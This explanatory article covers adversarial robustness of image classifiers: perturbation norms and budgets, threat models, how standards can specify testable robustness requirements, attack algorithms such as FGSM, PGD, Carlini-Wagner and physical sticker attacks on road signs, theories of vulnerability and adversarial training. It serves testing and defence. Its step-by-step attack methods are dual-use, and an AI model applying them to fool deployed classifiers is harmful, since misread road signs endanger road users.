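# Adversarial robustness requirements for machine-learning models: optimised perturbations and how standards specify them

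## What adversarial robustness means and what a standard can require

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In the classic case, an image classifier recognises a photograph of a road sign, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier reports a different sign. The changes look like faint noise, but an optimisation procedure has computed them to fool that model. Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, estimated that there were more than 3,000 papers on the subject. Security specialists also use the term evasion attacks. Because the vocabulary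 has varied, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), issued a report meant to give the field a common language.

A regulator or car maker that wants adversarial robustness has to specify it in terms that a test laboratory can check, and most of those terms come from the mathematics of the attack.

### From pixels to scores

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Each is an integer from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f that takes this list, x, and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. For example, a model for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a widely used collection of road-sign photographs, returns 43 scores, one for each class of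 sign.

A loss, written L(f(x), y), measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the right sign a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives it 0.1. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss rises as each number it depends on increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the pixels so that the loss rises.

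### Norms and the budget

"Slightly" needs a measure. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes added to the image. A norm turns that list into a single size, and three of them dominate the field. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any one number. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 counts how many numbers changed at all (strictly it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one). Take a grey image of three pixels with the values 120, 200 and 60:

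| Altered image | Perturbation δ | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123, 196, 60 | +3, −4, 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 124, 204, 64 | +4, +4, +4 | 4 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 120, 150, 60 | 0, −50, 0 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The limit on how much an attacker may change an input is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and it is meaningful only when the norm is specified. A budget of 4 in L∞ allows the top two rows but not the bottom one, while a budget of 1 in L0 allows only the bottom row.

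The most common budget in research is 8/255 in L∞, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps in either direction on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the full range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats this as the standard case for CIFAR, a family of small-photograph data sets. Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image, that L2 budget moves each by about 2.3 steps, but an attacker can instead use it all to move one value by half its range. These budgets are conventions that researchers picked so that the true label should survive any permitted change. Researchers did not derive them from what an attacker on a road could do.

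### The attacker's problem and robust accuracy

With a loss and a budget in hand, the attack becomes an optimisation problem, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out in this form for a given image x with label y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum loss over permitted perturbations is then 1 if an adversarial example exists within the budget and 0 if none does. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this maximum is 0, meaning the model classifies them correctly under every permitted perturbation. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because the unperturbed image is also permitted. In practice, attackers maximise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, because a loss that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient.

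Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of practical size. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, a 32-by-32 colour image has up to 17 permitted values for each of its 3,072 numbers, or roughly 10 to the power 3,780 permitted images, and the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack may cause more errors, so this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, often a loose one.

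A model's measured robust accuracy can fall slightly or sharply when a stronger attack is used. The top entry on the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 in 2021 had 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.58% robust accuracy under the ranking's standard battery of four attacks; a further attack lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%. The difference between attacks was much larger for the traffic-sign classifiers in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025). A quick one-step attack with a budget of 0.05 reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, by only about 2%, so a laboratory that ran only that attack would have passed it. At the same budget, an attack that searches in many small steps reduced the accuracy of all the models tested by more than 40–50%.

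### The same sign, damaged by chance or by choice

Fog, a dirty lens or a low sun may degrade a photograph of a 50 km/h sign. The share of such images that a model still reads correctly is its corruption robustness. A test of adversarial robustness instead uses an optimiser to change every pixel of the photograph slightly so that the model misreads it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions that approximate those found in the world, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance under small changes tailored to the classifier. Its benchmark applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities, without an attacker selecting among them.

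High accuracy under random perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to perturbations chosen by an attacker. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, a study linked to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on the German traffic-sign dataset, with 99.0% and 97.4% ordinary accuracy. Both scored at least 93.9% under Gaussian noise, rotation and changes of brightness or hue. Under adversarial L∞ pixel changes, the less accurate model still classified about half the images correctly, and the more accurate one virtually none. Both models were small and trained with few resources. The team expected a car maker's models to do better, but also expected specialised attacks to lower the scores further.

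Random testing cannot reliably find rare failures either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching that failure. An optimiser instead searches for inputs that make the system fail.

Adversarial robustness differs from robustness to natural changes in how the change is produced, which is hard to judge from appearance. Scratches and fading on a sign are natural wear when they happen by chance. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes wear patterns optimised to fool a classifier. They still worked after the researchers printed a 50 km/h sign and photographed it with a phone from several distances and angles. One of the attacks in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches for the pattern of sun, headlights or reflections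 that causes the most errors. Even the rotation score of Berghoff and colleagues is a worst-case figure, since an image fails if the test finds any rotation within the stated range that changes the answer.

Documents outside research make similar distinctions under different names. The German specification *DIN SPEC 92001-2* separates attacks with "mathematically optimized perturbations" from sensitivity to naturally occurring noise and outliers, according to its entry in the OECD's catalogue. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the EU's AI Act as covering unintentional causes under "robustness" and deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". On that reading, the Act addresses adversarial attacks in a different paragraph from the one on robustness.

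### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as having a 50 sign classified as a 120 sign rather than a no-entry sign. The threat model also specifies the norm and budget for the attacker's changes, and whether the attacker can edit the digital image directly or has to alter the physical sign.

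Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has access to its parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker does not but may send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box level, in which the attacker has no direct access to the model, and includes the attacker's computing effort in the specification.

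Researchers disagree about whether a test should assume a white-box attacker. *Divided We Fall* (2025) calls white-box access unattainable in the real world and useful mainly for research and testing. Carlini and colleagues favour assuming it, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that designers should assume the enemy knows the system because secrecy about a design seldom lasts. They add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. Assuming white-box access seems the safer default for a requirement, especially for models whose parameters anyone can download.

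An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it faces. The 2026 traffic-sign paper generated its adversarial images against fixed target models and used the same images to compare defences. This is a legitimate experiment, but it tests only an attacker who never responds to the defence, so it supports a much weaker claim than that a defence is "robust".

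A stated threat model also protects the developer. If a developer claims robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues would not count a successful attack with an L∞ size of 0.1 as breaking the claim, though the attack may be alarming. They argue that without a threat model, a claim tends to be either impossible or trivial to refute.

### What kind of document, and what kind of demand

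A standard sets out technical or quality specifications for products, processes or services, such as performance levels, terminology or test methods. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract attaches consequences to it, as EU law does for its harmonised standards. In the drafting rules of the international bodies ISO and IEC, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a system can conform without following any of the recommendations.

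What an ISO document can require depends on its type. An International Standard can set requirements, but some contain only guidelines. A Technical Specification covers a subject that is still under technical development, or on which immediate agreement on a full standard is not possible. A Technical Report may survey methods or describe the state of the art, but it does not specify requirements. A Publicly Available Specification is published quickly to meet an urgent need and lasts six years at most.

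Germany's standards institute, DIN, has a comparable fast route called the DIN SPEC. Under DIN's rules (DIN, 2024), a consortium needs members from at least three organisations, a simple majority approves the text, and a public draft is optional. DIN advertises the format as not requiring consensus, and any DIN SPEC can become the basis of a full standard.

Relying on draft standards is also risky, because an ISO text goes through committee, enquiry and approval stages before publication, and its wording can change on the way. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) had to take several of the definitions in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* from enquiry drafts. One of these drafts, for a quality model for AI systems, defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". That wording is harmless in a definition,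 but as a requirement no system could meet it and no laboratory could finish testing it.

A mandatory requirement, marked by "shall", can apply to a product, such as "the classifier shall reach a certain robust accuracy", or to a process, such as "the provider shall assess adversarial threats and record the result". An auditor can check both, but a provider can fully satisfy the process requirement with a classifier that fails on every attacked image. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) made a related complaint in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, saying that existing international work tends to focus on the organisation using AI, while the Act needs standards about systems and products. The JRC also conceded that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system.

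### Seven parts of a testable requirement

Berghoff and colleagues ended their study by calling for concrete test criteria and compulsory checks against them. The requirement "The classifier shall be robust against adversarial attacks" uses "shall" and concerns a product, but two competent laboratories could test the same classifier against it and reach opposite verdicts. To prevent that, the requirement has to state seven things.

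1. The performance measure. Robust accuracy counts all test images; the score of Berghoff and colleagues counts only those the model already classifies correctly. A model with 90% ordinary and 60% robust accuracy gets 67% on their score.
2. The input domain, meaning the inputs for which the claim holds: which country's signs, at what distances, by day or also by night.
3. The perturbation set. For pixel changes this is the norm, the budget and the scale of the pixel values. For other changes it is a list of transformations with their ranges, and a rule on combining them. Berghoff and colleagues measured 94.7% for shifting the image and 93.0% for resizing it, but 85.5% for the two together.
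4. The attacker assumptions: the goal, the access to the model, the knowledge of the defence, and any cap on queries or computing effort.
5. The test procedure, down to the attacks and their settings, and whether the tester must also design an adaptive attack. The AlexNet result above depended on this alone.
6. The sample size, and how the tester draws the sample. A robust accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 random images carries a margin of about three percentage points either way; on the 12,630 test images of the German sign collection the margin is under one.
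7. The acceptance threshold, the measured value at which the system passes or fails. No formula supplies it, because it depends on what a misread sign costs. It also needs a rule for close calls: with a threshold of 60% and 1,000 images, a score of 61% is a pass if the measured value decides, and a fail if the whole margin has to clear the line.

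## How optimised perturbations make a model fail (from 2013)

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began as a search for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x, picked a wrong label t, and looked for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, on condition that the network labels x + δ as t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1

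Since a label that flips all at once has no useful gradient, the team replaced the condition on it with a loss that falls gradually as the score for t improves:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(f(x + δ), t)

They solved this version with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based routine. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. If c is too high, the image barely changes and the label never flips, while if it is too low, the label flips but the perturbation is larger than necessary. They searched over c for a small perturbation that still flipped the label.

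"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports tests of optimised perturbations on small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. The perturbations caused misclassification in every network and for every image tested. In one set of altered photographs, none of which showed an ostrich, AlexNet labelled every image "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255. Random noise did far less harm. On the digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hard for a person to read, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised perturbations of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

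The paper also found that a perturbation computed for one network can fool another. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. At their minimal size, perturbations computed for a network trained on the first half caused only 5.9% errors in an identically built network trained on the second half, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the team enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, they caused 43% errors, against 2.7% for noise of that size. The enlarged perturbations caused 98% errors in a network with different layer sizes that was trained on the first half. An attacker who relies on perturbations carrying over to another network therefore has to make them larger than the minimum.

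### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up on finding the smallest perturbation and asked what an attacker could do in a single step with a fixed L∞ budget. Their answer, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. The attacker computes this gradient once and keeps only the signs of its entries, then raises by ε every pixel value whose increase would raise the loss and lowers all the others by ε. Discarding the sizes makes sense under an L∞ limit because the L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so once one pixel has moved by ε, moving all the others by ε does not increase the norm.

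| Model | Data | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout networks are built from pieces that are each linear. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole brightness range, which would be obvious in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it for MNIST because the digits are essentially black or white and people can still read them. Preprocessing had changed the scale of the CIFAR-10 images, so the 0.1 budget is not directly comparable with 8/255 either.

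Their best-known example used a much smaller perturbation, with ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. It changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave a photograph of a panda from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the picture with these labels and confidence figures.

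### Why many tiny changes add up

The paper's explanation starts with a simple linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the score is w·x, and a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ.

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001, and let the budget be 8/255, or about 0.0314. No single pixel value can then move the score by more than 0.001 × 0.0314, about three hundred-thousandths. If the attacker raises each value with a positive weight and lowers each value with a negative one, every contribution has the same sign, and they add up to

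150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 ≈ 4.7

With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about √150,528 ≈ 388 times a single contribution, or 0.012, rather than 150,528 times. Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, and a person would see similar faint noise in both.

Suppose the score is the log-odds of the correct class in a two-class problem. A model that gives the correct class a 99% probability has a score of about 4.6. The attacker's perturbation lowers the score by 4.7, to about −0.1, so the probability falls to 47% and the model picks the other class. The random perturbation changes the 99% probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

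For a linear model, therefore, no perturbation within the L∞ budget increases the loss more than the one the fast gradient sign method produces. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on the altered ones. The perturbation was a pattern of plus and minus signs that looked nothing like a 3 or a 7.

The factor of 388 depends only on the number of pixel values, and is 55 for a small CIFAR image. The 4.7 also depends on the size of the weights, and a model trained on larger images may well have smaller weights. The arithmetic shows how imperceptible changes can accumulate, but does not prove that larger images are always easier to attack.

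### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is nonlinear, so the best direction can change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as the standard test, building on an earlier iterated version of the one-step method.

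1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and so does any value outside the valid pixel range.
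4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and count the image as misclassified if any of the runs succeeds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

With a budget of 8, a pixel whose original value is 120 can take any value from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the step size is 2, two steps upwards would take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. The one-step method would leave it at 128. Here, the gradient for this pixel may have turned negative because the other pixels have also changed, in which case the next step lowers it to 126.

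Restarts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a run that only climbs may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks. If they are right, testers could use one good attack instead of many, but the experiments could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

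The number of steps affects the score. The same team hardened a CIFAR-10 network by training it on attacked images (adversarial training). Its accuracy was 87.3% on unmodified images. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy on their hardened MNIST network was 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points.

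Random restarts can lower a model's measured accuracy more than extra attack steps do. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports 57.4% accuracy for a hardened CIFAR-10 model under its usual attack. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered this by only 0.2 points, but an outside evaluator who added 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The evaluator used 1,000 images, so sampling error could account for part of the difference. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also tested restarts on newer architectures, running PGD from three random starts per input on several image transformers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attacks succeeded more often on every data set, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. A requirement that uses PGD therefore has to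 state at least the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the largest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the 2013 question of how small a successful perturbation can be, and changed almost every part of the optimisation. The L2 version of their attack solves

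minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

where, for a target class t and the network's raw scores Z,

g(x′) = max( [highest score of any class other than t] − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The term g measures how far the target class's score is below the leading class's. If the leading class scores 10 and the target 3, g is 7, and the optimiser can lower its objective by narrowing the gap. With κ set to 0, g stops falling once the scores are equal, and the optimiser can then lower the objective only by shrinking the perturbation. With a larger κ, g keeps falling until the target leads by κ, which makes the model more confident in its mistake.

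They compared seven versions of this term. Some were computed from probabilities and were almost flat around an image the network classified with high confidence, so c had to be enormous to start the search and was then far too large once it had begun. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier attacks, found adversarial examples every time, but its perturbations were on average roughly a quarter larger than those from the score gap.

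The attack keeps pixel values valid by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimising w freely. It sets c by binary search for the smallest value that still produces the target label. In their comparison, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image with 10,000 steps at each, though 1,000 steps usually came close to the best result. They also rounded the finished image to whole pixel values, because their perturbations were small enough for rounding to undo some of them.

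The gain over the one-step fast gradient sign method was greatest on hard targets. In a test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the attacker had to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong label out of 1,000. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of images, however large a perturbation was allowed, and an iterated version succeeded on 99%. An L∞ variant of the new attack succeeded on all of them with an average change of 0.006, or about 1.5 steps on a 255-step pixel scale.

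It also exposed a weakness in how people had been testing defences. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to smooth a network's responses, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image. Distillation had made the raw scores about 100 times larger, so the probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and the computed gradient of the usual loss became zero. The earlier attacks needed that gradient, so they failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

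PGD gives the pass rate at one perturbation budget, while Carlini–Wagner gives the size of the smallest perturbation it finds for each image, which lets a tester calculate the pass rate at any budget. For example, an image whose smallest known perturbation measures 0.33 passes at a budget of 0.25 and fails at 0.5. Like robust accuracy measured by an attack, these distances can be too high but never too low.

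### Attacks without access to the gradients

All these attacks need the model's gradients. An attacker who lacks them can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and applying it to the target. The surrogate may be a public model for the same task or one that the attacker trains on the target's outputs. Carlini and Wagner found that raising κ helps, because an image that fools the surrogate by a wide margin is more likely to fool another model too.

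How well this works depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD images from three sources:

| Where the attacker computed the perturbations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| The hardened network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, hardened the same way | 64.2% |
| A copy of the network with ordinary training | 86.0% |

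Accuracy without any attack was 87.3%. A laboratory that used only an ordinary surrogate would have concluded that the attack hardly mattered.

Query attacks work directly on the target model. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. Doing this one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient of a 224-by-224 photograph, so practical methods use fewer queries. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without estimating a gradient. HopSkipJump needs only the final label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, uses binary search to move it towards the original until it reaches the boundary between two labels, and estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby points. *Unreasonable Effectiveness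 of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that Square Attack can break defences that only hide the gradient. Even testers with full access to the model can therefore use query attacks to check whether a high PGD score comes from robustness or from a stalled optimiser.

### Stickers and spectacles

An attacker who alters a physical road sign cannot directly set the pixel values in the camera's image. The camera records the sign from changing distances and angles, in changing light, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The attacker therefore usually photographs or simulates the sign in many positions, optimises a single pattern to minimise the average loss over all of them, and confines the changes to an area that a sticker could cover.

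Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, designed black and white stickers for a stop sign in this way. Their road-sign classifier classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every photograph taken from a set of fixed distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot in a moving car. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which did not have to locate the sign in the street scene. Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames to fool face recognition. In photographs taken indoors under steady lighting, one wearer was identified as the actress Milla Jovovich about 88% of the time. For other pairs of wearer and target, the rate ranged from about 16% to 100%.

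Neither attack fits an L∞ budget of 8/255. The stickers greatly change a small part of the image, so a test limited to faint noise over the whole image would not include them.

### Why the weakness exists

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, so rare that a random sample never hits one, even though one lies close to every image. That would explain why random noise is harmless. But if adversarial examples were confined to tiny isolated pockets, there would be no obvious reason for two separately trained networks to have them in the same places.

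Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to optimised perturbations because designers build them from nearly linear pieces, which are easy to train. If so, the direction of a perturbation should matter more than its exact position, and when they followed one direction outwards from an image, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. Networks trained on the same task should also share weaknesses, because they learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear design that responds only near stored patterns, still got 55.4% of altered digits wrong, but with an average confidence of 1.2%.

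*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption. Many networks divide their input space into a huge number of regions, and the output is exactly linear within each. If the explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version should share a region. The paper found that they did not, and that the path in the FGSM direction crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. It concluded that this falsifies the assumption. That conclusion seems too strong if the claim is only that small contributions accumulate, since a path can cross many regions with similar slopes. Carlini and Wagner had measured the scores along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found them mostly linear,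 with correlations above 0.9. But the one-step method fails on hard ImageNet targets where small repeated steps succeed, which shows that a single linear approximation misses much of the model's behaviour.

Another family of explanations attributes adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry and depends little on how networks work. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the 150,528 values of an image were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that a classifier got 1% of such images wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all images would then lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of a misclassified image, and at least 99% within 4.65, wherever the errors were. Two random images would lie about 549 apart. On this view, every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples near most inputs, and the only remedy is to make errors far rarer. Real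 photographs are nothing like independent draws from a normal distribution, however, so the result does not carry over to them directly.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, objected that such theories often fail to capture what happens in practice, and proposed that the weakness comes from the data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears or a tail. The paper defines a feature as a function h of the image x. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y · h(x) is positive, and *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after an attacker has picked the worst permitted perturbation of each image. The theory is named after non-robust features, which are useful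 but not robustly useful.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the wrong class. The researchers chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training image, then perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A dog relabelled "cat" still looks like a dog to a person, so the resulting data set appears mislabelled. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested the network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

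The new network learned useful patterns from the adversarial perturbations, which it should not have done if they were meaningless quirks of one network. With randomly chosen labels, it reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a harder version, the new label always depended on the old one, so that every dog became, say, a horse. A network that relied on the visible content would then do worse than chance, because that content consistently points to a wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%. The theory also explains why attacks transfer between models, since any model trained on similar data will pick up similar faint patterns. Of five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the ones that transferred attacks fooled most often.

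Gabriel Goh replied that some visible features of the new class may leak into the perturbations. Goh's own measurements showed that this could explain only a small part of the accuracy with random labels, and in the harder version the visible features work against the right answer. Preetum Nakkiran's objection was more damaging to the title's claim. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and claimed only that non-robust features are one cause of the problem, which would remain even if someone removed all the other causes.

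Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each type is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the copies' answers, it has probably altered a feature of the data. If the copies' answers barely change, it exploits a flaw in one particular set of weights, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. Bugs were fragile. After slight cropping, rotation or recolouring, about 86% of adversarial images built not to transfer to other networks were classified correctly again, while about 95% of ordinary PGD examples were still misclassified. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of the successful attacks at very small budgets were bugs, while most at larger budgets used features. The method assumes that separately trained copies learn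 similar boundaries between classes, which holds better for some architectures than for others. The results still give a reason to distrust transfer tests at small budgets, since bugs by definition do not transfer.

The same paper weakens another of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robustified" training set that contained mainly the features a hardened network uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. They took this as evidence that the weakness comes more from the data than from the training method. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment at 8/255, the resulting model had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The robustified images still contained non-robust features by their measure.

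The most recent explanation is based on superposition, in which a layer of a neural network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Researchers who study networks' internal representations have found signs of this. A layer with only 20 dimensions can keep at most 20 concepts at right angles to each other, so if it stores 100, some must overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. Usually few concepts are active at once, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can activate many together. If 1,000 concepts each overlap with "stop sign" by 0.05, and a perturbation activates each of them by 0.02, the total is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, as much as a real stop sign might produce. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied to the network's internal concepts instead of pixels.

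Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes this vulnerability, using toy networks that squeeze 100 concepts into 20 dimensions. Vulnerability generally rose as they made the networks rely more on superposition, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, images perturbed with PGD activated about 2.8 times as many concepts in the last stage as ordinary images did, by an indirect measure. They could not directly vary superposition in a real network, so it remains unknown how much of the vulnerability superposition causes there.

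Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made the prediction more exact in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In a small linear network with a narrow middle layer, they derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between the classes and compared it with the one that PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. Attacks transferred between two such networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their concepts differently and 98% of the time when the arrangements matched. Image transformers also showed the predicted pattern, though mostly after the researchers inserted a narrow layer to force the overlap. The researchers describe superposition as sufficient for the weakness but not necessary, so fragile features and bugs could also be causes.

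Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is nevertheless the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a network must store fewer concepts in the same space to become robust. Mądry and colleagues had observed a similar tradeoff in 2017. When they trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, though they learned the ordinary task without trouble.

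## Training against attacks, and tests that overstated its success (from 2017)

Larger networks did learn from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of this adversarial training as one formula, in which θ stands for the network's parameters:

minimise over θ the average, over all images x with labels y, of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation, and the minimum outside represents ordinary training on the perturbed images. Many earlier defences targeted particular attacks, whereas this formula covers every perturbation within the budget. If the average loss were close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation of those images would fool the network.

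### An attack inside every training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training alternates between an approximate attack and a small correction:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack each one with PGD, using the network as it currently stands. For CIFAR-10, the team used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
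3. Move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
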